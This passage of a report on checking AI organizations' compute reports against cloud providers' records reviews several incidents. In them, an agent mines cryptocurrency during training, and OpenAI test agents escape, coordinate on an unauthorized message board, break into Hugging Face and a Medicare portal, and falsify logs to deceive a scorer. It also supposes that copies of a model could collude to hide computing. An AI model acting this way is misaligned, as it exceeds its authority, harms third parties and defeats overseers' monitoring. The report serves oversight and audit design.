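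The usage total had given the first warning, but it didn't show who the intruder was, and he could have altered it. The staff therefore attached printers to the incoming lines and recorded everything he typed. Even an intruder with full privileges on the computers couldn't detect the printers.

The telephone bills of a defense contractor in Virginia then showed how far the intruder had gone. He had been dialing other computers through the contractor's modems, and the bills listed hundreds of short calls across the United States. By matching the calls with logs at other sites, Stoll and his colleagues found more targets and learned that the attacks had begun many months before the laboratory noticed them. The contractor tightened access to its modems after they alerted it. It had presumably been receiving this evidence with every bill, but apparently nobody had checked whether its own staff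 had reason to make the calls.

When an intruder takes over a company's cloud account, the provider correctly measures the intruder's usage and bills the company for it. The company finds out only if someone questions the bill.

Tracing the intruder to Germany took nearly a year. During ten of those months, he tried to enter about 450 computers and got into more than 30, and almost none of their operators noticed.

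A nine-second error was noticeable only because the laboratory's books normally balanced almost exactly. AI projects rarely keep such exact accounts, as the DynaCell biologists' crashed and unfinished runs showed. An organization that records its crashed and idle hours as they occur would have fewer gaps with innocent explanations, so its auditor could investigate much smaller gaps.

### A firewall alert during an agent's training

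*Let It Flow* (2025), by researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes how they trained an AI agent called ROME. The agent practiced in sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to keep its programs away from other systems. The researchers reported that Alibaba Cloud's firewall alerted them to suspicious traffic from their training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. They suspected an ordinary break-in until they compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the agent had caused the traffic, although nobody had told it to mine.

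The bill probably wouldn't have revealed the mining. It used accelerators that the team already had for training, so the count of assigned chip-hours would have been the same without it. Training might have taken longer and eventually cost more, but a larger bill wouldn't have shown that mining was the cause.

The firewall's operator and the researchers belonged to the same corporate group, so the alert wasn't independent in the way a bank statement is. It was still useful because it came from a system outside the agent's sandbox. The researchers needed their own records to explain the alert, since the firewall could show where the traffic came from but not why the agent had sent it.

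### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents running on the models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior, relying on messages and transcripts from OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

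Hugging Face knew nothing about the test. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it discovered the intrusion through its own security telemetry, which an AI system screens for suspicious patterns. The agents first extracted data from one of its production machines on July 11. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 and announced the attack on July 16. By then, it had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and had concluded that AI agents were behind them, but it didn't know which model the agents ran on.

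OpenAI had warnings before Hugging Face did. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, around late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the correct test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

On July 4, the agents were so active that they knocked out the server that supplied them with software. An alert the next day led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders rebuilt it, and the cyber tests resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand how much it mattered that the agents were communicating.

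On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to an outside storage account where its agents had left files, including credentials for Hugging Face. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on July 20, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave in August and credits this exchange with showing OpenAI that its own agents were responsible.

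The identification came nine days after the break-in, when the two companies compared their records. The records matched on credentials, an account and a server name rather than on totals.

### Whether a compute provider's records helped

OpenAI's report doesn't mention any billing or metering record when explaining how the company found the source. METR's work did not cover how OpenAI conducted its investigation.

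The agents took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running on Modal's machines, and used it as a base for part of their attack on Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a technical timeline in which Hugging Face says it retrieved some of the agents' logs from this base while fighting off the intrusion. It matched them with its own platform's logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Although Modal hosted the machine that held the agents' logs, there is no sign that Modal's own records contributed to the reconstruction. According to OpenAI, Modal confirmed that the agents hadn't compromised its platform.

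Comparing OpenAI's total computing with a provider's bill would almost certainly not have exposed the attack. OpenAI had started the test itself, so an honest report would have listed the hours as evaluation, and its total would have matched the bill.

The attack would have been hard to notice even if the hours had been undeclared. Under the earlier assumptions of a model with 200 billion weights, 100 tokens a second per agent and 10% utilization, 1,200 agents would need about 485 accelerators. Running those for five days would take about 58,000 chip-hours, or 0.4% of the 14.4 million on the November bill. The real figure depends on the size of OpenAI's models, which its report doesn't give, but it would have to be many times larger to stand out from ordinary crashes and idle time.

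### Tampering with the inside records

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, apparently to deceive the test's automated scorer rather than human investigators. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The falsifications it saw were small trials, and the agents' preparations for them remained visible, but METR couldn't rule out more extensive ones it had missed.

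OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors receive. That statement comes from a discussion of training, so the two findings may concern different runs. Either way, an investigator would want a second set of records from outside OpenAI, and Hugging Face could supply one. However, the agents could have reached those records too, because they had gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems.

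People needed AI to read the records because there was so much material. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for most of its analysis, and acknowledges that the model missed some of the falsified entries. After commercial models refused to process the attack data, Hugging Face ran another developer's model on its own machines. A board that uses an AI system to review outside records should likewise choose one unrelated to the systems under review.

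OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It claims the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight, and the June 27 alert didn't stop the test.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), the site refused the agent some information, but the agent bypassed the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Asianet Newsable's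 *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reported that neither the government nor OpenAI had found evidence that the agent accessed personal health data.

OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11, after 54 days, while reviewing its agents' past activity. It had begun the review partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 30 days later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and others, describes the notice as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff read it on September 11, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

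The portal's servers could have recorded the intrusion at several points, because they refused some requests, released non-public files and accepted new files. But neither the government nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly what the portal's logs contained or whether anyone had read them before September. Services Australia may have had no useful record, or one that nobody examined.

In this case, OpenAI found in its own records what the outside party had apparently missed. But it might not have gone back to check June without Hugging Face's discovery. The disclosure also depended on people at OpenAI who were willing to search the records and report what they found. In an AI-run organization, the agents might control both the search and the reporting.

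### Usage totals and security logs

| Incident | Record that first raised suspicion | Who kept it | Kind of record | Time taken to find the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory | Accounts of computer time | The laboratory | Usage total | Nearly a year of tracing |
| ROME's training | Firewall alerts | Alibaba Cloud | Security log | Not stated |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Security alerts and telemetry | OpenAI, and separately Hugging Face | Security log | 9 days after the break-in |
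| Medicare portal | Records of the agents' past activity | OpenAI | Activity log | 54 days after the break-in |

Berkeley was the only case in which a usage total gave the first warning, and the laboratory kept that total itself. In the three AI cases, the agents took forbidden actions on computers their developers had already assigned to them, so a provider had little or no extra computing to count. Security and activity logs could reveal the behavior because they recorded individual actions. They were also available sooner than a final monthly bill, which would have arrived weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

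These incidents are a poor test of how well usage totals would serve boards. Most became known because an agent or intruder crossed a network boundary or entered someone else's system. A company that secretly trained a successor on its own rented cluster might do neither, leaving no victim to investigate it. But it would need many chips, and the provider would count them. Usage totals may have led to few discoveries simply because few people have compared them with anything.

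A board should ask its provider for security alerts as well as chip-hours, and have both sent to an auditor outside the company. The auditor also needs the authority to act on an alert, because OpenAI's staff had traced the agents' scanning to the right test two weeks before the break-in but let the test continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. A board could adopt the same rule for its provider's alerts, although a provider may hesitate to send alerts about one of its largest customers.

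## Whether providers have reason to keep honest records and disclose them

A cloud provider has good business reasons to measure a customer's computing correctly but few to tell anyone else the result. In the November example, the provider billed the company for 14.4 million chip-hours, and the company's report accounted for 12.9 million. The board will learn of the difference only if the provider counts correctly and is willing to share its count with someone other than the customer.

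### Why billing favors an accurate count

Customers dispute bills that are too high, and a provider that bills for too little loses money. If the provider's meter missed the 1.5 million chip-hours that the company left out of its report, the provider would lose $3.75 million in one month, at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, and would still have to pay for the electricity those chips used.

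The provider's wish to be paid protects the board more than the customer's complaints do. A company hiding some of its computing wouldn't object to a bill that undercounted it, and in an AI-run company the systems that check the invoice may be the ones that ran the hidden job. An overcount is less dangerous because it would make the company look worse than it is, and the company would have good reason to challenge it.

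A flat fee for reserved capacity weakens the provider's incentive to keep accurate records of use. The provider still has to know how many accelerators it has reserved, since it can't rent the same machine to two customers. But because the fee doesn't depend on use, an error in the hourly record of launched and idle machines would cost neither side anything, so neither has much reason to look for one. Under such a contract, the board can rely more on the number of accelerators reserved than on the record of used and idle hours.

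Partnerships between providers and AI developers also affect the incentive to keep honest records. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, describes three such deals. The developers received discounted computing and had to spend a large part of the provider's investment on that provider's own cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending". Both companies still need accurate usage records to track how much of the commitment remains, but the discount means the provider loses less money on each chip-hour it fails to record.

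### Providers that own part of their customers

The three partnerships were between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. According to the FTC staff, the partnerships gave the providers significant equity in the developers and some rights to a share of their revenue. To varying degrees, the providers also had rights to be consulted, to exert some control or to be the developer's exclusive supplier. By then, the publicly reported investments came to $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. The staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal, and most of their evidence dated from September 2024 or earlier.

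More recent figures show how much one provider can depend on one developer. According to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which cites TechCrunch's account of a regulatory filing, Microsoft owned 24% of OpenAI at the end of September 2026. It received $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI that quarter, almost 11% of its total revenue. OpenAI then still owed it $7.2 billion for past transactions, an amount that doesn't count as extra revenue. Microsoft didn't separate payments for cloud services from its share of OpenAI's revenue. If the whole $10 billion had been for cloud services, it would have equaled 30% of the $33.2 billion Azure earned that quarter.

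Future orders were even more concentrated. The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI* reported that OpenAI accounted for about $281 billion, or 45%, of the $625 billion in commercial contracts that Microsoft had signed but not yet fulfilled. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the other 55% came from a broad range of customers.

If a provider in this position revealed that its customer had filed a false report, it could lower the value of its own shares in the customer, make a large debt harder to collect and lose future orders. The customer might also switch to another provider. OpenAI once had to buy its cloud services from Microsoft, but Infobae reports that an April 2026 agreement lets it use other providers.

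Owning shares in an AI developer, lending to it or receiving part of its revenue doesn't give a provider a reason to keep false records. Shareholders and creditors want to know what a company is doing, and a provider that receives a share of the revenue needs honest accounts to calculate it. FTC staff found that the providers they studied had access to data on their partners' finances, customer usage and models. Such a provider may know more about an AI developer than any other outsider, and may also have the most to lose by disclosing what it knows.

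### Competitors, sister companies and chip vendors

All three providers also develop their own AI models, so they compete with their customers for sales and, when supply is short, for accelerators. According to The Decoder, Microsoft said it gave its scarce GPUs to its own products first, then to its research teams, and then to Azure customers.

A provider that competes with its customer might be too willing to report on it, since it could gain from damaging a rival. It could also gain from asking for more detail than a check requires. The FTC staff warned that providers might use what they learn about their partners to develop competing products. Customers therefore have a stronger objection to a provider examining their jobs than to it giving an auditor a monthly total. If the provider reports a suspicion instead of a total, the auditor should find support in another record before accepting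 it.

Sometimes the same company is both provider and developer. Google, for example, rents out accelerators and also trains its own models on them. The people who keep the records then answer to the same executives as the people whose work is recorded, so the records aren't independent in the way a bank's records of its customers are. Heim and colleagues include such companies in their proposals so that a developer can't escape oversight by classifying its computing as internal.

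Chip vendors have a similar conflict when they invest in their buyers or lend them money. Nvidia, for example, has invested in OpenAI, which depends heavily on Nvidia's chips. A vendor that lends against a cluster has good reason to keep an accurate list of the chips, because they are its collateral. It has less reason to publicize a discrepancy that could leave the borrower unable to repay the loan or buy the next generation of chips.

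### Silence is easier than a false answer

A board should worry more about a provider failing to answer an auditor than about it giving a false answer. A provider that wanted to protect its customer would seldom need to lie, because it could much more easily leave the auditor's request unanswered, reply months late, or suggest that the auditor ask the customer. A false figure would also contradict the provider's own invoice and could expose it to a claim of fraud.

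The board can reduce this risk before any dispute arises by having the company's cloud contract authorize the provider to send the auditor a monthly total for all the company's accounts. This permission matters because the provider has a duty to keep customer information secret. With a standing arrangement, nobody at the provider has to decide each month whether to embarrass a customer, and the auditor will notice if a figure doesn't arrive. Only human directors should be able to change the arrangement, because otherwise an AI system that manages the contract could cancel it.

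Routine delivery works less well for security alerts than for monthly totals. A total is due regardless of what the customer did, but the provider has to judge which alerts are serious enough to send. The contract can leave less to the provider's judgment by listing the kinds of alert it must always send.

### Intrusions into the provider's systems

An honest provider's records can be false if someone else has altered them. In the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents gained administrator-level access to another company's systems, though there seems to be no public case of an AI agent altering a cloud provider's billing data. An AI-run company's systems would already have valid accounts with the provider, and they might have advance information about which figures the board would request.

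To hide 1.5 million chip-hours this way, an intruder would have to change several records consistently. If it lowered only the bill, the provider's list would show machines assigned to a customer that wasn't paying for them. If it also changed the list, the activity log would still show when the machines started. Even if all three records matched, the machines would still draw electricity.

The provider could make changes to old records easier to detect by sending the auditor signed totals every hour. If an intruder then altered an old record, it would no longer match the auditor's copy. The copies wouldn't help if the intruder had tampered with the meter itself, because the readings would be wrong from the start.

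### The same AI model on both sides

Outside records lose some of their value if the same AI model runs both the customer's business and the provider's operations, which could easily happen. FTC staff found that some partnerships let cloud providers build the developer's models into their own products, and a provider might also use those models to maintain its metering software.

The two companies could then make the same mistakes. Suppose the customer's report leaves out some computing in 5% of months, and the provider's count has a similar gap in 1%. If these errors were independent, both records would be wrong in about one month out of 2,000. If half the provider's errors instead came from a weakness in the model that made the customer's systems fail at the same time, both would be wrong in about one month out of 200. The figures might match if both systems had overlooked the same machines.

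Copies of one model might also cooperate deliberately. A copy that maintained the provider's meter could protect a copy working for the customer, perhaps without communicating with it if both had the same aims. This risk is still hypothetical, though large numbers of agents did coordinate without permission in the Hugging Face attack. Separate ownership alone would not make the provider an independent check, so a board could ask its provider which AI models can change the metering code or billing data, and require a human or an unrelated model to approve those changes.

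### Know-your-customer rules

Since commercial incentives don't ensure disclosure, researchers and governments have considered legal duties. Banks already have to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the United States require companies that supply large amounts of computing for AI to carry out such checks too.

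The proposed scheme would apply above a threshold of total operations, which a provider can estimate from chip-hours. The government would adjust the threshold as developers learned to train models more efficiently. Providers would verify their customers' identities, look for fraud, keep records and report customers who fit a high-risk profile. They would also have to cooperate with each other, presumably because a customer could otherwise stay below the threshold by splitting its work among providers.

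Know-your-customer (KYC) checks would strengthen the weakest part of a provider's records, the information about who its customers are. If the provider had to identify each account's ultimate owner, a company would find it harder to hide its computing under another name.

Egan and Heim also considered that an AI agent might try to obtain computing for itself, for example to make more copies of itself. They wanted providers to confirm that every customer was a legitimate legal entity. An AI-run company is a legal entity, so it would pass this test even if no human directed its purchases. The proposal was also mainly about training, so it would not cover running thousands of undeclared agents on a finished model.

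### The 2023 executive order and the 2024 cloud rule

Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, adopted part of this approach. According to Heim and colleagues, it called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. American developers had to report their own large training runs, but their cloud providers did not have to report them. Heim and colleagues recommended that providers also record and validate the largest-scale computing by domestic customers, which would have created an outside check on the developers' reports. The government had not adopted this recommendation when the order ended in January 2025.

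The Commerce Department proposed the cloud rule on January 29, 2024. The rule was meant to detect and prevent foreign malicious cyber activity, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes the text as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The rule would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. Providers would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

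A provider would have had 15 days to report after learning that a foreign customer was training a large model with potential for malicious cyber use. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of accelerator. The provider would have had to certify that the report was true and complete, and to correct any error within 15 days of discovering it. The drafters also anticipated providers that own part of their customers. In one example, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits. The company has to report the transaction if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train such a model.

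These duties would have helped in checking a compute report, but the rule required nothing more for an account once the provider had verified that the customer and all its owners were American. If the company in the example were American, its provider would have verified this and reported nothing about the 14.4 million chip-hours.

Critics questioned even this limited version. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, argued that the proposals would be ineffective, create privacy risks and make American cloud companies less competitive. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group, objected that the definition of covered services had no coherent scope and that the rule didn't adequately explain what a compliant identity program involves.

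The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that providers would have to demand documents from American users just to find out whom the rule covered. It also argued that the reports on foreign customers would conflict with an existing privacy law. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommended that the Commerce Department proceed with only the identity checks for now and explain more clearly what it wanted to achieve by monitoring AI.

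The criticism about competitiveness is strongest when a rule applies only to American providers, since customers can move abroad. It matters less when a board asks for one total about its own company. The complaint about scope applies to any disclosure duty, because a provider can't give a consistent answer unless the law defines what to count. AGORA lists the department's rule as proposed but not enacted, and one of the two orders it was based on, Executive Order 14110, has been revoked.

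### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Commerce Department has since adopted a different rule about cloud computing. On November 16, 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced an interim final rule that took effect three days later, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The rule is meant to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting advanced chips that they can't legally import. Suppliers need a license to send such chips to a foreign data center if they know the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries.

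TPP stands for total processing performance. It is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives a similar figure of about 750. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, almost a quarter of the European Union's systemic-risk threshold.

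The rule also covers chips already installed. If a foreign data center starts providing more than this amount to a restricted company, the change counts as a transfer that needs a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the computing allocated to each group of related customers across linked sites and to include audit rights in their contracts.

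A provider that built such a system could answer a board's questions more easily. The system would also need to record time, because TPP measures only capacity. A customer that rents 760 H100s for one day has the same TPP as one that rents them for a year, but uses only 1/365 as many chip-hours.

The rule also gives foreign data centers a reason to answer suppliers' questions. Suppliers have to ask how a data center checks its customers, including who owns them, and keep records of those checks, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center doesn't give enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem before proceeding. The questions extend to the customer's own customers, because the rule covers intermediaries that train models for restricted companies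 or provide models to them.

The monthly reports are much narrower. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, with an exclusion for recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Katten explains that an exporter using this exclusion must report its shipments to BIS every month. The reports identify the products shipped but don't include how many chip-hours anyone used afterward.

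The rule serves export control and does not check a domestic organization's own report. Suppose the company in the example is headquartered in the United States, rents its machines there and has no customers in the restricted countries. Its 20,000 H100s amount to about 316 million TPP, or 26 times the threshold. The provider still wouldn't have to tell the government or the board how much of that capacity the company used.

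One exception does require a report on a customer's computing. A data center can serve a restricted company without a license if the computing is only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products to shoppers. The supplier must then give BIS the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and a description of its checks, according to Katten. An earlier Commerce Department draft would have gone further by requiring foreign operators of medium-sized clusters to disclose how they used their infrastructure and let American officials inspect it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The department withdrew the draft in March 2026.

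The new rule may also change. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and its legal authority to issue the rule is uncertain. BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that its export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to expand its authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

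### An auditor's right to ask

State measures on AI audits now under discussion, including Illinois SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405, could bring the checks closer to an organization's own reports. How much such a law would help verify a compute report depends largely on whether it gives the auditor power over outside record-keepers. Requiring a developer to undergo an audit doesn't by itself oblige its cloud provider to answer the auditor. Without an explicit power, the auditor would need the developer's authorization and the provider's cooperation, as in an ordinary bank confirmation.

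An effective duty to answer would have to cover domestic customers and specify who may ask, what figure providers must report (such as chip-hours assigned to all accounts under common control), and by when. The 15-day limit in the 2024 proposal would be short enough for monthly reports. A provider that answered honestly would need protection from a customer's claim that it had breached confidentiality.

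Penalties for false records would support this duty but couldn't replace it. If the law punished only false statements, a cautious provider would have a reason to say as little as possible, so refusing to answer needs consequences too. A board can borrow the November rule's approach by treating the company's compute report as unverified and withholding approval for more computing until the provider answers. This pressures the customer as well as the provider, which helps if the customer is discouraging an answer.

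### Checking the provider's meter

A provider can hire an independent accountant to examine the controls that affect its customers' financial statements, and can give customers the resulting SOC 1 report. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year, so it is more useful for checking a meter.

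The auditor should check what the accountant tested. A report might cover building security and software changes without testing whether the provider assigns every machine-hour to the right account. Even a good report on metering wouldn't confirm the company's 14.4 million chip-hours, because the accountant tests the metering system, not each customer's total. The provider also pays for the report. Ordinary tests may not reveal a weakness that an AI system with months to search could find.

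Test purchases would provide more direct evidence. An auditor could open an account, rent 100 eight-accelerator machines for exactly ten hours, and compare the provider's figure with the expected 8,000 chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, this would cost $20,000. Boards could use repeated tests to estimate the meter's error rate, but the tests wouldn't show whether the provider treated a valued customer differently.

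To detect that, the board needs a record-keeper that doesn't own part of the customer or depend on its business. If the provider deliberately left 1.5 million chip-hours out of its answer, the omitted machines would still draw an average of about 2.9 megawatts throughout November. A separate data-center operator might notice that its power readings were higher than the provider's figures implied, but an operator whose main tenant was the provider would also have a conflict of interest. The electricity supplier has less reason to protect either company, but at a site whose computers draw 100 megawatts, the missing chips would account for only about 3% of the computing load. That may be too little to prove the answer false, but a provider hiding a much larger cluster would have to expect the supplier's records to contradict it.

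## Confidentiality: what a provider can disclose about its customer

A provider willing to answer the board still has a duty to keep its customer's affairs confidential. Whether it may disclose that it billed 14.4 million chip-hours for November depends mostly on who is asking and what the customer agreed to beforehand.

### What usage records give away

A rival could learn a lot from a series of monthly totals, even if each one looks harmless. If the company kept its 20,000 H100s for 90 days, a rival could calculate that it had enough compute for a training run of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, and might guess when the new model would be ready. A sudden drop in usage could suggest that the company was short of money, since November's chip-hours would cost $36 million at $2.50 each. Separate accounts help an auditor test claims about safety research, but they also make the totals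 more sensitive, because a breakdown by account would show the company's research priorities.

Telemetry can reveal how the company trains its models. Suppose power readings show that the cluster completes one training step per second. At 40% utilization, it performs about 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP in that time. A rival who knew that the model had 200 billion weights, and therefore needed 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, could calculate that each step processes about 6.6 million tokens, a choice the company may want to keep private. Traffic between machines could also show how the company divides the model among its chips.

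A provider that competes with its customer already has the totals, so it learns nothing new by sending them to an auditor. It could use the audit as an excuse to collect more telemetry, so a board can ask only for records the provider already keeps. The board can also have the contract bar the provider from using those records to develop its own AI.

### Contracts and trade secrets

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all restrict their own access to what customers store and run. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) summarizes their policies. Amazon discloses customer content only when the law or a binding government order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and answers only valid legal demands, such as subpoenas. Google's terms are less explicit and let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

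These promises mainly protect content, such as code, training data and models. Microsoft classes a customer's address and payment information as non-content data, and a count of chip-hours seems to be non-content data too. Heim and colleagues found that providers already share some customer records with other companies to prevent fraud, assess credit risk and market their services. However, a negotiated contract for 20,000 accelerators would very likely include a general confidentiality clause, which could cover how much computing power the customer rents.

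Trade-secret law could also apply. In the United States, it protects information that is valuable because rivals don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A monthly total could qualify, and a provider that disclosed it in breach of a duty of secrecy could be sued. Federal law protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This might protect a provider's employee who reported an illegal training run, but it wouldn't cover sending a routine monthly figure to a board.

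### The Stored Communications Act and European data protection

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 American law, limits what companies that store or process data for the public may disclose. Without consent or another exception, a provider can't give anyone the contents of communications or volunteer other customer records to a government. It can give those other records to a private party. The Act therefore lets a provider send a usage total to a board's auditor more freely than to a regulator.

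A government can still compel disclosure. According to slides from a Stanford course, American authorities can use a subpoena to get basic details, such as a customer's name, address and login history, but need a warrant for stored contents. Detailed usage logs probably fall between the two and require a court order, for which the government has to show less than for a warrant.

The distinction between contents and ordinary records also matters for an organization whose agents run on another company's model. Stanford CIS's *The SCA Requires a Warrant for AI Users’ Prompts and Models’ Responses* (2026) argues that a model's prompts and responses count as contents. The token count on the bill is presumably an ordinary record, so an auditor could get it without reading what the agents wrote.

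The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. A company's monthly usage total doesn't identify anyone, but an activity log may contain employees' names and IP addresses, even when an AI agent was using their credentials. The provider could remove these details or replace them with codes before sending the log to an auditor.

Sending European records to American authorities is harder. Heim and colleagues note that the European Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for transferring data to the United States because they didn't adequately protect Europeans' privacy. They suggest providers could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based.

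### The Fourth Amendment after *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government or anyone acting for it, so it doesn't apply when a board requests a usage figure under its company's contract. It might apply when a regulator demands the same figure, if courts decided that customers could reasonably expect their usage records to stay private.

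Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. In 1979, the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to dialed telephone numbers, which the telephone company recorded for its own purposes. Lu expects courts to apply it also to records of the compute a customer bought and used.

The Court has since narrowed the doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a case in which police used a court order under the Stored Communications Act to obtain 127 days of location data from a suspect's phone. The Court held in 2018 that the Fourth Amendment protected this data even though the suspect had shared it with his phone companies.

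In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a robbery had asked Google which phones were nearby at the time. The Supreme Court decided that this was a search, even though the request covered only about two hours. It repeated an earlier contrast between location data and "telephone numbers and bank records", which are less revealing.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, draw two questions from the decision: how sensitive the information is, and whether the customer shared it because it wanted the other party to use it. A count of chip-hours gets little protection under either question, because it reveals nothing intimate about a person and the customer expects the provider to use it to calculate the bill. Stored code and training data have a stronger claim to protection, because they resemble the emails and documents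 that the Court said users reasonably regard as their own.

Mondaq's *The Fourth Amendment Moves To The Cloud* notes that the decision could extend to other cloud data, but that the justices disagree about how far. Telemetry is an uncertain case because customers don't hand it over to be read, but providers need it to run their machines.

It would also be legally safer for a regulator to ask about one named customer than to ask for every customer above a certain number of chip-hours. The broader request would be a reverse search, which starts with the data and looks for a suspect. Stanford CIS discusses a pre-*Chatrie* paper in which Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argues that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorize such searches and that they likely violate the Fourth Amendment. Ohm's main examples were searches of people's keywords and locations, which are more personal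 than chip-hours.

### The dispute over encryption backdoors

Lu argues that compute monitoring could revive an old dispute about encryption backdoors, which companies build so that a government can get around encryption. In 2016, the FBI demanded that Apple write software to bypass the security of a shooter's iPhone. Apple fought the demand in court, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the court settled the question.

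A cloud customer can often keep its own encryption keys so that the provider can't read its data. The provider can still report chip-hours without the keys. But the Commerce Department's 2024 proposed cloud rule would have required providers to report certain foreign training runs based partly on what the model might be able to do. A provider can't judge that from chip-hours, and Lu warns that a rule of this kind could push it to build a way into the customer's encrypted work.

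If a provider searched its customers' data only because the law required it to, courts might treat it as the government's agent, and the search would then have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. Forcing a provider to write software that defeats its own encryption might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the provider would have to act against its public promises of privacy.

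The First Amendment claim is less certain. Courts protect code that expresses ideas, but many treat purely functional code differently, and the Apple dispute left no precedent. The Fourth Amendment claim has critics too. Lu cites Orin Kerr, a law professor who argued in 2001 that encrypting a message can't by itself create a right to privacy. Lu also concedes that the 2024 proposal probably wouldn't have turned providers into government agents, since it required them only to report what they already knew, not to search for more information.

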